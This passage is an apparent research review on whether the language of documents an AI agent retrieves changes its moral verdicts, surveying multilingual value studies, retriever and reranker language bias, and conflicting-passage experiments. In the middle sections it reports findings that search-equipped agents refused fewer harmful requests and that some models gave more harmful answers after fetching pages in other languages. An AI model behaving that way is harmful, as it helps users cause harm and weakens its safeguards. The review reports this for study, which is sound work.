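# Does the Language of a Retrieval Corpus Shift an AI Agent's Values and Judgments?

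## What a retrieval corpus is and how it could affect judgment

A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents that an AI system can search while it works on an answer. It is separate from the training data, the far larger body of text from which the language model learned. Companies, courts and hospitals connect general-purpose models to such collections so that answers draw on current or private documents, and they can replace the collection without changing the model. Researchers usually study whether the documents make the answers more accurate. They have paid less attention to whether the documents, and the language they are written in, also change what the system judges to be right, what it prioritizes and what it refuses to do.

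Suppose a family mediation service has two offices that run the same model, but the system searches English documents in one office and Arabic documents in the other. A caseworker in each office asks the same question in English: whether a son has wronged his sister, as she claims, by keeping all of the house that their mother left him in her will. The first answer might be that he has not, and the second that he owes his sister a share. This example is invented, but Arabic collections of this sort exist. *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (2026) tested search over 381 articles of Saudi family and evidence law, using the facts of 200 court cases as queries.

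The Arabic documents may have given the model different values, but the two offices differ in several ways, most of them unrelated to values.

### From question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the standard way to connect a model to a corpus. The user sends a question, the query. A retriever compares the query with the passages in the corpus (a passage is a short piece of a document, often one paragraph) and returns the k passages that score highest. Some systems add a reranker, a second component that puts those passages in order of estimated usefulness. Software then pastes the passages into a template, together with the query and an instruction to answer from the documents, and the language model writes its answer from the assembled text. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give the last step as a formula, which in words reads:

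r = G(instruction + passages + query)

Here r is the response, G is the language model, and the plus sign means joining pieces of text. Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(instruction + query), with a different instruction, and the model can draw only on what it learned in training. An and colleagues used English Wikipedia as the corpus and cut it into 20,464,398 paragraphs. Their retriever was BM25, an old but still strong method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It gave the model the top five paragraphs for each query (k = 5).

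G is the same in both offices, so any difference between the answers must come from the text it receives or from chance. The query is part of that text, and the retriever also uses it to select the passages. If C is the corpus and R the retriever, the passages are R(query, C), and the full expression is r = G(instruction + R(query, C) + query). A caseworker who translated the question into Arabic would change the wording the model receives and might also change the evidence.

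### What an agent adds

Plain RAG searches once, usually in the user's own words. An agent is a language model that takes several steps on its own to finish a task. It writes a search, reads the results, judges whether they are enough, and often searches again in different words. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents on hard research questions. The one built on the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 25 searches per question, and about 30 after the researchers translated the supporting documents out of English. Some agents also choose whether to search at all, including those studied in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

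In an agent's search loop, an early passage can shape every later search. An agent that first reads a ruling about fixed inheritance shares will probably look for more on fixed shares, but it might also find a document that corrects its first impression. For this reason, Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, warn that a corpus effect measured in single-turn RAG is neither an estimate of the effect in an agent nor a lower bound on it. This warning applies to much of the available evidence, which comes from single-turn systems.

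An agent also chooses which language to search in. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models instructed to reason in French sometimes sent French queries to a German knowledge base. On the open web, the search language determines which part of the web an agent sees, so a multilingual agent partly chooses its own corpus. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions that cannot be answered by searching in only one language. One question involves the town of Čelinac. In the database behind the test, the church in its first clue has a usable name only in French, and the person in its second clue has one only in Serbian. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 69.7% of the questions correctly on average. About two thirds of the errors that the researchers could classify came from agents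 that never covered all the necessary languages, although few of those agents had searched only in the language of the question.

### Four possible causes of a changed judgment

The phrase "an Arabic corpus" runs together several things that an experimenter would want to pull apart.

Query language is the language in which the user or the agent asks. If the second caseworker had typed the question in Arabic, the verdict might have changed before the agent retrieved any documents. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *One Model, Many Morals* that the same models' moral judgments differ across six languages, including Arabic, with no corpus attached.

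Document language is the language in which the model reads the passages. To isolate its effect, one could translate the first office's English passages into Arabic, keep everything else the same, and check whether the verdict changes. *MLAIRE* (2026) reports a similar comparison for factual questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received non-English questions with either an English passage or a passage of the same meaning in the question's language. With the English passage, the model was markedly less accurate and less reliably answered in the language of the question.

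Content origin is the community or editor that a passage came from, and it doesn't change when the passage is translated. If an Arabic ruling on inheritance still leads to the stricter verdict after being translated into English, the Arabic language is not the cause. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) explains that origin should matter because the more faithfully a model follows its material, the more of the material's stance carries over into the answer. Users want that faithfulness on factual questions, but on controversial ones it lets whoever selected the documents influence the answer.

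Finally, the mere presence of retrieved text could affect judgment. Even a passage about jazz could in principle change the verdict in a prompt about the sister's house. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) tested something similar in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page on one of six music genres before each item of a values questionnaire, and the genre significantly changed the scores of a 2023 version of ChatGPT on nine of ten personal values. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put morally irrelevant short stories, such as one about a bad smell, before moral scenarios. When the scenario was a real dilemma, the probability of choosing a given action changed by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the mood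 of the story. Three of the four models were small, all the material was in English, and GPT-4.1, the largest, was generally affected less than the others.

Researchers disagree about how much of retrieval's effect in real systems comes from the mere presence of added text. Yu and colleagues found that agents with search refused fewer harmful requests than the same models without it, and suggest that the mere presence of retrieved content is responsible. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested that idea in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by giving five open models random harmless documents. The models' answers were safer in this condition than in any other, including the one with no documents. Some answers may have counted as safe only because the model couldn't find an answer in its documents and so didn't give one. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that added text makes models less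 cautious. Irrelevant text can shift a model's judgment, but the direction depends on the text and the outcome being studied.

Besides the language of the documents, the languages a model reasons and answers in may affect its verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately set the language of the written rationale. The language of the rationale accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation in judgments as the language of the dilemma. Outside ethics, *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) tested all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese as the languages of instruction, content and response, and found that the response language made the most difference. Arabic documents might therefore affect a verdict indirectly, by leading the model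 to reason or answer in Arabic.

### What counts as a value shift

A value shift is a repeatable change in an agent's judgment, priority or refusal that follows a change of input and exceeds run-to-run noise. This noise arises because language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent can give different verdicts on identical documents.

To measure how much the corpus affects answers, Ning and Li enlarged a searchable collection of web pages from one segment to seven and asked the same model 400 factual questions twice at each size. Answers from the small and large collections differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the same collection differed 10.9% of the time, so about 10 percentage points are attributable to the change in corpus. If they had asked each question only once per collection, they would have overstated the effect by a factor of two. On 40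 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with the large one. A value shift would show the same pattern in the model's verdicts.

When scores barely vary between repeated runs, a difference larger than that variation is weak evidence of a shift. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared the scores of eleven models on the same items in two languages. Reruns in one language changed the scores by at most 0.0013. The scores of two models from the Russian company Yandex differed between languages by 0.009 to 0.020, but none of those differences was statistically significant. A shift should hold across many cases as well as across many runs of one case.

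A change in tone is also not a value shift. If both offices conclude that the son should share the house, they agree, even if one of them puts it more gently.

Changed facts are harder to set aside, because facts should affect moral verdicts. Suppose the English documents describe a legal system in which a parent may leave a house to anyone, and the Arabic documents describe one in which each child has a fixed share that no will can remove. Under the first law, the son is keeping his own property and the only question is whether he ought to be generous, while under the second he is keeping something that belongs to his sister. A judge who consistently thinks that people may keep what is theirs and must hand over what is not would clear him in the first case and condemn him in the second. So if the offices serve families under different laws, the same values require different verdicts. If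 both are asking about one family in one city, only one of the laws applies, and the office that relied on the other has made a legal mistake. To find a value shift, a tester has to state the applicable law in the question and check whether the verdict still changes with the corpus.

Other additions fall in between. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to moral scenarios, and nearly all the models became more willing to break the moral rule at stake, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A detail about consequences can be a good reason to change one's mind, but an emotional detail may or may not be. Real documents contain all of these together, and there is no formula for separating the legitimate influences from the rest.

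### The missing experiment

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that tests whether the language of a retrieval corpus changes how a working agent responds to moral dilemmas. Such a study would give one agent the same dilemmas with different corpora, including translated copies, to separate the effect of language from the effect of where the texts come from. The evidence for or against an effect has to come from related experiments.

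In the closest study, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) sent 296 harmful requests to ten models. Each request included the address of a web page that would help with it, and the models could choose whether to fetch the page. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the answer one at a time. Translating the request out of English raised the average fetch rate from 46.9% to 67.4%. Translating only the page did not consistently make the answers more harmful. The average change was −0.9 points in four small open models and −3.1 in four commercial ones, and most answers stayed in English. When the researchers required the commercial models to answer in the page's language, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly in Chinese and Hindi.

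This is some reason to suspect the content of the Arabic documents before their language in the case of the two offices, where the question is in English and only the documents differ. The evidence is weak because refusing to help with a crime is a different task from weighing a brother's claim against a sister's, the pages were all designed to have the same slant, and none of them was in Arabic.

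Another experiment, on territorial disputes, comes closer to testing contested judgments by changing the language of the documents. Lu and colleagues tested the most realistic agents, but only on questions with a single factual answer. With the best retriever, the agents' accuracy fell by roughly 16 to 23 points once the evidence was no longer all in English.

| Study | What varied | What it measured | What it lacks |
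|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | Language of the dilemma | Moral judgments | Any retrieval |
| Li and colleagues | Language of dilemma and of reasoning | Moral judgments | Any retrieval |
| Shaw and colleagues | Irrelevant text before the case | Moral judgments | A second language, a retriever |
| Ning and Li | Size of the corpus | Factual answers, net of noise | Moral cases, a multi-step agent |
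| Lu and colleagues | Language of the documents | Factual accuracy of agents | Moral cases |
| Nawal and colleagues | Language of request, page and answer | Fetching and harmful answers | Moral dilemmas, variation in origin |

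## How a model's judgments change with language before anything is retrieved

The two mediation offices could differ in the language of their questions as well as their documents, since staff who work with Arabic documents will often ask in Arabic too. Measuring the effect of a corpus therefore requires knowing how much the language of the question, and of the model's reasoning, can shift its judgments without the corpus. Researchers have estimated this from real conversations, political articles and moral dilemmas, and their estimates vary a lot with what they count as a judgment.

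### Warmth and rigor in real conversations

The largest study of everyday use is *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, which develops Claude. It covers 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, one with no single right answer. Anthropic sampled equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

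An earlier Anthropic study had found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's responses, and the researchers merged these into 339. A Claude model then marked which of the 339 were present in each conversation. The researchers reduced these results to four axes using dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that replaces many related measurements with a few summary ones. Each axis runs between two groups of values: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. For example, encouragement and positive framing move a conversation toward the warm end of the second axis, while accuracy and transparency move it toward the rigorous end.

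People who write in different languages may also want different things, so the researchers controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The four axes capture 15% of the remaining variation between conversations, but this is not the share that language explains.

Language made the most difference on two axes, warmth versus rigor and candor versus execution (a focus on getting results). Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with polite phrasing, humor and praise for the user's ideas. It expressed the most rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic, where it leaned toward brevity, and most cautious in English, where it leaned toward depth. It stood out for candor in Dutch and for execution in Indonesian.

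These differences aren't value shifts if only the tone changes. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. That difference would matter, because one of them might invest and the other might not. But the researchers measured which values the responses expressed, and didn't test whether the conclusions differed or what users did next.

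The labels may also be unreliable, because Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them and may have labeled the same behavior differently in different languages. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages and could not rule out some remaining bias. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences in Claude's behavior between languages. It suggests that the amount and type of training data vary by language, or that Claude is following each language's conversational norms. Its researchers say they "aren't yet sure" how much of the variation is desirable.

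### Political articles in sixteen languages

Experimenters can avoid the differences between users by writing the requests themselves. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) sent matched requests to 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and renewable energy. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favor of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. One English prompt asked for "a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies".

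The researchers then converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a simple classifier to tell the model's favorable passages from its unfavorable ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The neutral point is the average position of the neutral passages, so it is measured against the model's own writing and not an outside standard of neutrality. If a model's neutral articles on immigration resemble its favorable ones more closely in Thai than in English, its neutral point is higher in Thai.

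On all 14 topics, the neutral point varied more between languages than between models, with a standard deviation typically 3.4 times as large. Over the whole experiment, language accounted for 62% of the systematic variance (the part that depends on the model, language or topic), the choice of model for 12% and the topic for the rest. A company worried about slant in its Thai articles would therefore gain little by switching models.

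The systematic part, though, makes up only 12% of the variance. The other 88% came from differences among the ten prompts within each combination of model, language and topic. That share barely changed when the researchers turned off random sampling, so most of this variation comes from how the request is worded. Comparing one article in each language would therefore tell us almost nothing about whether a model leans differently in the two.

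It would be convenient if each language had a constant lean, because a developer could then measure it once and subtract it. To see why this fails, write the neutral point for one model as a sum:

neutral point = overall average + language effect + topic effect + language-by-topic effect

A fixed correction for each language removes only the language effect, which accounts for 1.01% of the total variance. The language-by-topic effect accounts for 6.42%, so about 86% of what language contributes would remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutral point in Arabic is 0.3 higher than in English on democracy and 0.3 lower on immigration. The average difference is zero, so the correction would change nothing. Subtracting 0.3 from every Arabic score would remove the gap on democracy but double it on immigration. A developer would need a separate correction for each language on each topic,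 and would have none for a topic nobody had tested.

The split between 1.01% and 6.42% can't by itself rule out a constant political lean, because being "for" something doesn't have the same political meaning across the 14 topics, which include both national identity and gender policies. A language with a steady conservative lean would score high on national identity and low on gender policies, and the calculation would count that as a topic-dependent effect. However, Amayuelas and colleagues also examined the topics one by one and report that no language was uniformly more conservative.

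Translation is a harder problem for the study because every model received the same translated phrases. The models' patterns were similar, with the average of ten models predicting the eleventh at a correlation of 0.61. Similar training data could explain this, but so could a slightly loaded translation that all 11 models read. As a partial check, the researchers compared near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within one language. Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Wording could account for a good part of the language effect, but translated phrases would have to differ by more than near-synonyms do to account for all of it.

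### When the "yes" changes and the judgment doesn't

In a test of moral verdicts, the choice of model mattered more than the language, the reverse of the result for political articles. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages, and collected 1.1 million replies. They scored each story from 0 to 1 by how often the model reached a given verdict. When the same model judged the stories in two languages, its scores correlated at 0.88 on average and differed by 0.10 per story. When two models judged them in the same language, the correlation was 0.81 and the difference 0.15.

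The gap was similar on contested stories alone (0.70 against 0.62), and it disappeared on clear violations, which every model condemned in every language. When the models answered in their own sentences instead of picking a lettered statement, changing the language moved the scores by only 0.07 per story, about as much as changing the required answer format within one language.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. A verdict on a particular act leaves less room for slant than an article on immigration does. Huang and colleagues also used two translations of each story and wrote their questions separately in each language, which should reduce the influence of any one phrase. Several of their models are also newer and stronger. These two studies don't establish which difference matters most. The question about the house calls for a verdict on a particular act,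 so the moral stories are the closer match.

Huang and colleagues also found a flaw that could affect many older results. Researchers often ask a yes-or-no question in several languages and count the yeses. But someone who disagrees can answer the English question "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no", and a Japanese speaker who answers *hai* ("yes") to a neutral negative question like this normally means that they disagree. A researcher who counts every yes as approval can mistake these differences in usage for a change of judgment. In the team's tests, the first word of a reply conflicted with the meaning of its whole sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

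Even with plain questions, every model preferred "no" in every language, by an amount that depended on the combination of model and language. Asking each question in both directions corrects for this. For example, a model might judge an act wrong 60% of the time when asked "Was it wrong?" and 80% of the time when asked "Was it right?". The average, 70%, is the model's judgment, and half the difference, 10 points, is its preference for "no". If a researcher asked only "Was it wrong?" and the preference for "no" was stronger in Korean than in English, they would report a moral difference between the languages that might only be a difference in how often the model answers "no" regardless of the question.

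### Separating the dilemma from the reasoning

A model that gets a question in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too, so comparing its English and Chinese answers can't show whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning changed the verdict. Li and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations of question and reasoning language. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. They set the reasoning language with an instruction such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." Nine of their 13 models could handle all four combinations.

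In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict whom he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when the story and its reasoning were both in English, and supported them when both were in Chinese. When the story was in one language and the reasoning in the other, its verdict followed the language of the reasoning.

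The table gives the share of Reddit dilemmas in which two of the models blamed the person who wrote the post. Ernie comes from the Chinese company Baidu.

| Language of dilemma | Language of reasoning | Ernie 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 54.9% | 42.7% |
| English | Chinese | 33.7% | 40.0% |
| Chinese | English | 57.4% | 43.4% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 30.9% | 44.8% |

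Ernie is 24 points more lenient when the stories and reasoning are both in Chinese than when both are in English, and the difference comes mainly from the reasoning language. An ordinary test would compare only these two conditions, the first and last rows, and could not identify the cause. Switching only the reasoning to Chinese lowers the share by 21.2 points when the stories are in English (second row) and by 26.5 points when they are in Chinese, an average of about 24. Changing only the language of the stories moves the share by 2.5 or 2.8 points, depending on the reasoning language. For Claude, neither change averages as much as three points.

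Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.16 points on average, and changing the story language moved it by 3.46. The Chinese dilemmas gave almost the same figures, 6.88 and 3.34. These results are the basis for the claim that reasoning language matters about twice as much, but that ratio depends heavily on a few models. When told to reason in English about a Chinese story, Ernie did so in only 37% of the Reddit cases, which makes the third row of the table less reliable than the second. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.46.

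These are net changes, so they leave out reversals that cancel each other. When the language of the Reddit stories changed, Ernie reversed 28.0% of its verdicts, but the reversals in the two directions almost cancelled out. When the reasoning language changed, it reversed 32.1%, mostly toward leniency. On the Reddit dilemmas, all nine models reversed about as many verdicts when the story language changed as when the reasoning language did. On the Chinese dilemmas, four models reversed more when the story language changed. Changing the reasoning language therefore shifts verdicts more consistently in one direction, but it doesn't clearly affect more of them. The researchers ran each version once with random sampling turned off, so they have no direct measure of how many verdicts would flip if they repeated the test.

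The instruction to be "a native Chinese speaker" also gives the model an identity, which may cause part of the shift. When Li and colleagues asked for answers in Chinese that applied English moral standards, the shift became smaller but did not disappear. Length may also contribute, since the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. The translations are a less likely cause, because reasoning language still had about twice the effect in the eight models tested when Google Translate replaced the original translator.

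To test whether the models' priorities had changed, the team estimated, for each model and language, how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted blame. The ranking of these considerations stayed nearly the same across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, but the overall severity of the judgments changed. The team therefore describes the result as a drift in calibration rather than in values. It would still count as a value shift in the sense used here, because the verdicts change. However, it suggests that a model applies similar priorities more leniently in Chinese rather than adopting a different morality. If foreign-language passages can lead a model to reason in their language, a Chinese corpus could produce the same leniency even when the question is in English.

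### Local values or uneven training?

On one view, Arabic text reflects the values of the people who write it, and a model answering in Arabic reproduces those values. On the other, the model has roughly one set of values, learned mainly from English, and its training has worked less well or less evenly in other languages. The first view, unlike the second, predicts that answers in each language will match the opinions of the people who speak it.

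Farid and colleagues tested this by comparing models' answers to dilemmas in six languages with judgments people had given in the same language. They measured agreement using F1, which is 1 when a model always matches the human majority. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The gap between English and Arabic suggests that Arabic prompts don't bring out the values of Arabic speakers, since the models would then have agreed with both groups about equally well. Part of the gap could come from disagreement among the people, because a model can't score well when they are divided. In a second test, which used judgments from Chinese annotators, the models also did slightly better in English than in Chinese, and they did best in Russian.

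The reasoning also varied less by language than the differing verdicts would suggest. In Qwen-3.5-27B, the model that Farid and colleagues examined most closely, utilitarian arguments, which judge an act by its consequences, were the most common kind in every language except Hindi. Hindi answers relied more on duty, which the researchers consider broadly consistent with earlier work on South Asian ethics. Yet the models agreed least with native speakers in Hindi, so reasoning in a locally familiar way does not seem to ensure that a model judges as local people do.

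A lack of local text in the training data doesn't explain this. The same team traced phrases from the answers of OLMo-2-32B, a model with public training data, back to the training documents that contained them. Most of the documents with a known web address were in the language of the answer (89% for Chinese, and more for Arabic, Hindi and Russian). A shared phrase doesn't prove that a document influenced the verdict, but the result counts against the idea that training on local text is enough to give a model local moral views.

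In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's answers in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The answers varied with the language, but they matched the surveys best for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, and they understated how much those countries differ from the rest. The answers stayed close to typical Western values on personal and bioethical questions but were more spread out on political violence.

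Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, offer a possible explanation for this unevenness. They asked whether a multilingual model is like one person who speaks many languages or a crowd who each speak one. They used questions from the European Values Study in eight languages, with the survey's own human translations. They put each question to a model in 5,760 versions, varying the language, the order of the answers and small details of formatting. Of more than thirty open models, only seven answered consistently enough to study further.

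The models' answers varied with language on some topics but not on others. All seven models, in all eight languages, rejected the idea that employers should favor men over women when jobs are scarce. They agreed almost as consistently that same-sex couples make equally good parents and that taxes should help to prevent pollution. On work and family duties, their answers differed between languages. Asked whether adult children have a duty to care for ill parents, Qwen2.5-72B agreed in five languages, was neutral in two and disagreed in one. Labat and colleagues suggest that developers train their models directly against discrimination and other harms, and that this training carries over to every language, while answers to questions it doesn't cover are left to vary. They didn't test this explanation, and the models date from 2024. If it is right, a dispute between a brother and sister over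 a house is one of the questions on which answers are left to vary.

The best evidence for local values comes from *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026). Powdthavee reasoned that people who live with corrupt officials learn to judge bribery or tax evasion less harshly, and that their language may preserve this attitude. If so, a model's judgments should differ between languages more on bribery than on deceiving a friend, because how wrong that is doesn't depend on how well the government works. Six models rated such cases in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, in two studies with hypotheses fixed in advance.

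In the first study, the prompts described the institutional problem openly, for instance by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit. Judgments differed between languages, but not significantly more on these cases than on the private ones. This is a problem for the theory, because the private cases had nothing to do with institutions. In the second study, Powdthavee left it unclear whether the institutions were working, and judgments differed more between languages on the institutional cases than on the private ones (p = 0.007). But the main planned comparison, between the unclear cases and the openly described ones, was not significant (p = 0.086).

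Powdthavee also tested whether judgments differed more between languages when their countries' institutions differed more. Across all nine languages, the correlation was weak and not significant (0.158). Without Chinese it was 0.517 and significant, but Chinese was excluded only after the results were seen. The private cases also used two versions of each translation while the unclear cases used only one, so the quirks of a single translation could have made the unclear cases look more divided. These results justify repeating the test with Chinese excluded in advance, but they don't yet show that language passes on a community's experience of its institutions.

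A model's judgments could also change with language, without local values or poor training, if it treats the language as a clue to where the story takes place. In another case that Li and colleagues describe, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. In English, a model judged the request unreasonable. In Chinese, it sided with her and mentioned that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Nothing in the original post placed the family in China, but some of the translations did change the setting, replacing YouTube with the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and a text message with WeChat. A model that always told guests to respect the customs of the house could reach both verdicts with the same values. To rule this out in the sister's case, a tester would have to state in the question where the family lives, which customs it follows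 and which law applies.

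## Which languages get retrieved and which passages the model relies on

Suppose the mediation service merges its collections, so that both offices search the same English and Arabic documents. A caseworker who asks in English and one who asks in Arabic could still get different answers. The retriever may select different passages, and even if it selects the same ones, the model may rely on different ones to answer. Researchers have measured both effects, though nearly always with factual questions.

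### How the search treats different languages

A keyword method such as BM25 can hardly connect an Arabic question to an English passage, because the two share almost no words. Multilingual systems use embeddings instead. An embedding model converts the question and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents meaning, and the retriever ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

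similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, and the score approaches 1 as their directions align. In a perfect multilingual model, a passage and its translation would have the same vector and so the same score. Real vectors also reflect the language of the text, which raises the scores of passages in the question's language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Arabic ruling that answers an English question scores 0.62 and a vague English leaflet scores 0.66. If the system passes only the highest-scoring few results to the model, the ruling may be left out.

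Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, measured this head start with 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi about a fictional festival and a fictional war. They used fictional events so that models could not already know about them. The version published in 2025 gives a second reason, that real controversies may trigger a model's safety training, especially in English. With eight embedding models from three companies, 68% of the ten highest-ranked documents were in the language of the question, compared with 20% for an even split. The pattern was much the same for opinion questions about the war and factual questions about the festival.

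The embedding models differed in which foreign language they ranked next. For German, Chinese and Hindi questions, an older OpenAI model ranked Arabic documents above those in other foreign languages, while its successors ranked English ones higher. A service that upgraded its search software could therefore change which documents its caseworkers see, even if it kept the same collection and language model.

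### How much does the reranker lose?

Many systems retrieve a few dozen passages and then use a reranker to choose among them, so a fair reranker could in principle correct the retriever's preference for certain languages. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *All Languages Matter*. Their retriever fetched 50 passages for each of about 2,700 questions from Wikipedia in 13 languages, and a reranker kept five. With BGE, a widely used reranker, English and the language of the question together supplied between 60% and just over 70% of the final passages (the paper gives both figures).

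That is not necessarily a fault, because the questions were translated from English and English Wikipedia may have better answers to them. To find out, the researchers estimated how well the model would score with an ideal choice of language. They sorted the 50 passages by language, had the model answer separately from the best five in each language, and kept the highest-scoring answer. The score is the percentage of the correct answer's three-character sequences that appear in the model's reply.

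| Model that writes the answer | Ordinary BGE reranker | Retrained BGE reranker | Best single language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9 | 49.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 |

The gap between the ordinary reranker and the ideal one was almost 15 points for both models. For Llama, it was 21 points on Arabic questions (32.7 against 53.6) and 9 on English ones. The best passages were spread over many languages, and the reranker's scores correlated only weakly with answer quality (below 0.2). For a question about who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*, the reranker put the passage containing the answer tenth and filled the top five places with passages in the question's language that didn't contain it.

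The 15 points overestimate how much language bias lowers the score, though. The ideal score comes from comparing up to 13 answers with the correct one and picking the best, which would raise the score even without language bias. A fairer baseline would be the best answer from random groups of the same 50 passages.

The retraining results also suggest that language explains only part of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that rerankers favor English because good training examples are scarce in other languages, so they built new ones from the usefulness of the passages. For each training question they collected 100 passages and kept up to five per language, which stops English from crowding out the rest. They narrowed these to the languages that gave the best answers. Four language models then answered from each remaining passage alone, and a passage counted as useful if the average score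 exceeded 0.8. Finally, they trained the reranker to reduce this quantity:

loss = −s(q, d⁺) + log Σ exp s(q, d)

Here, s is the reranker's score, d⁺ is a useful passage, and the sum runs over that passage and the rejected passages it is compared with. The loss falls when the useful passage outscores the others, whatever language it is in.

With the retrained BGE reranker, the mix of languages moved more than halfway toward the ideal mix, with the distance between the two falling from 0.203 to 0.090 on a standard measure. Yet the answers improved by only one point, and by about two with another reranker. If the lean toward English and the question's language caused most of the gap, correcting half of that lean should have helped much more. However, a reranker can get the overall mix right and still choose the wrong language for individual questions. In the merged collection, a retrained reranker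 would therefore probably show English-speaking caseworkers more Arabic documents, but not always the ones they need.

### When passages in different languages disagree

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found little sign that models, even small ones, understand passages better when they are in the question's language, which might have explained why a model would rely on those passages more. They tested four models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions in 48 languages. In one test, the model read a passage that contained the answer and only had to choose a letter from A to D. Aya-Expanse-8B was right 55.0% of the time whether or not the passage was in the question's language, and 46.6% of the time without a passage. For the other three models, the passage's language changed accuracy by at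 most 1.4 percentage points.

Misleading passages lowered accuracy more, but their language made little difference. On open questions, three passages that lacked the answer lowered Aya's accuracy from 71.1% to 47.0% when they were in the question's language and to 47.7% when they were not. Across the four models, the largest gap between these two conditions was about four percentage points.

The language of the question matters far more in other experiments, which give the model two passages with conflicting answers. In *Faux Polyglot*, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus received two conflicting accounts of the festival or the war, each in a different language. The researchers translated the models' answers into English and compared them with both accounts. The answers resembled the account in the question's language 42% of the time, the other account 30% of the time, both only 9% of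 the time, and neither in the remaining cases. Every account appeared in every language, so differences in content cannot explain the gap between 42% and 30%.

Newer models show the effect more strongly. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built about 12,000 questions from facts in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia that were missing from the matching English article. In the "gap" condition, the model read both articles unaltered, so only the non-English one had the answer. In the "conflict" condition, the researchers inserted a false version of the fact into the English article. For example, the Japanese article on the businessman Shintaro Tsuji says that he spoke against war on TV Tokyo, while the altered English article says it was on Nippon TV. The model received the same two articles twice, once with the question in Japanese and once with it in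 English.

In the gap condition, the five larger models found the fact about equally often in either language, while the three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse in English. In the conflict condition, all eight models mostly repeated whichever article was in the question's language. On average, they gave the original article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English.

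In a follow-up with 100 of the questions, the researchers added four web pages, two in each language. The next table shows how often the answer matched the original fact.

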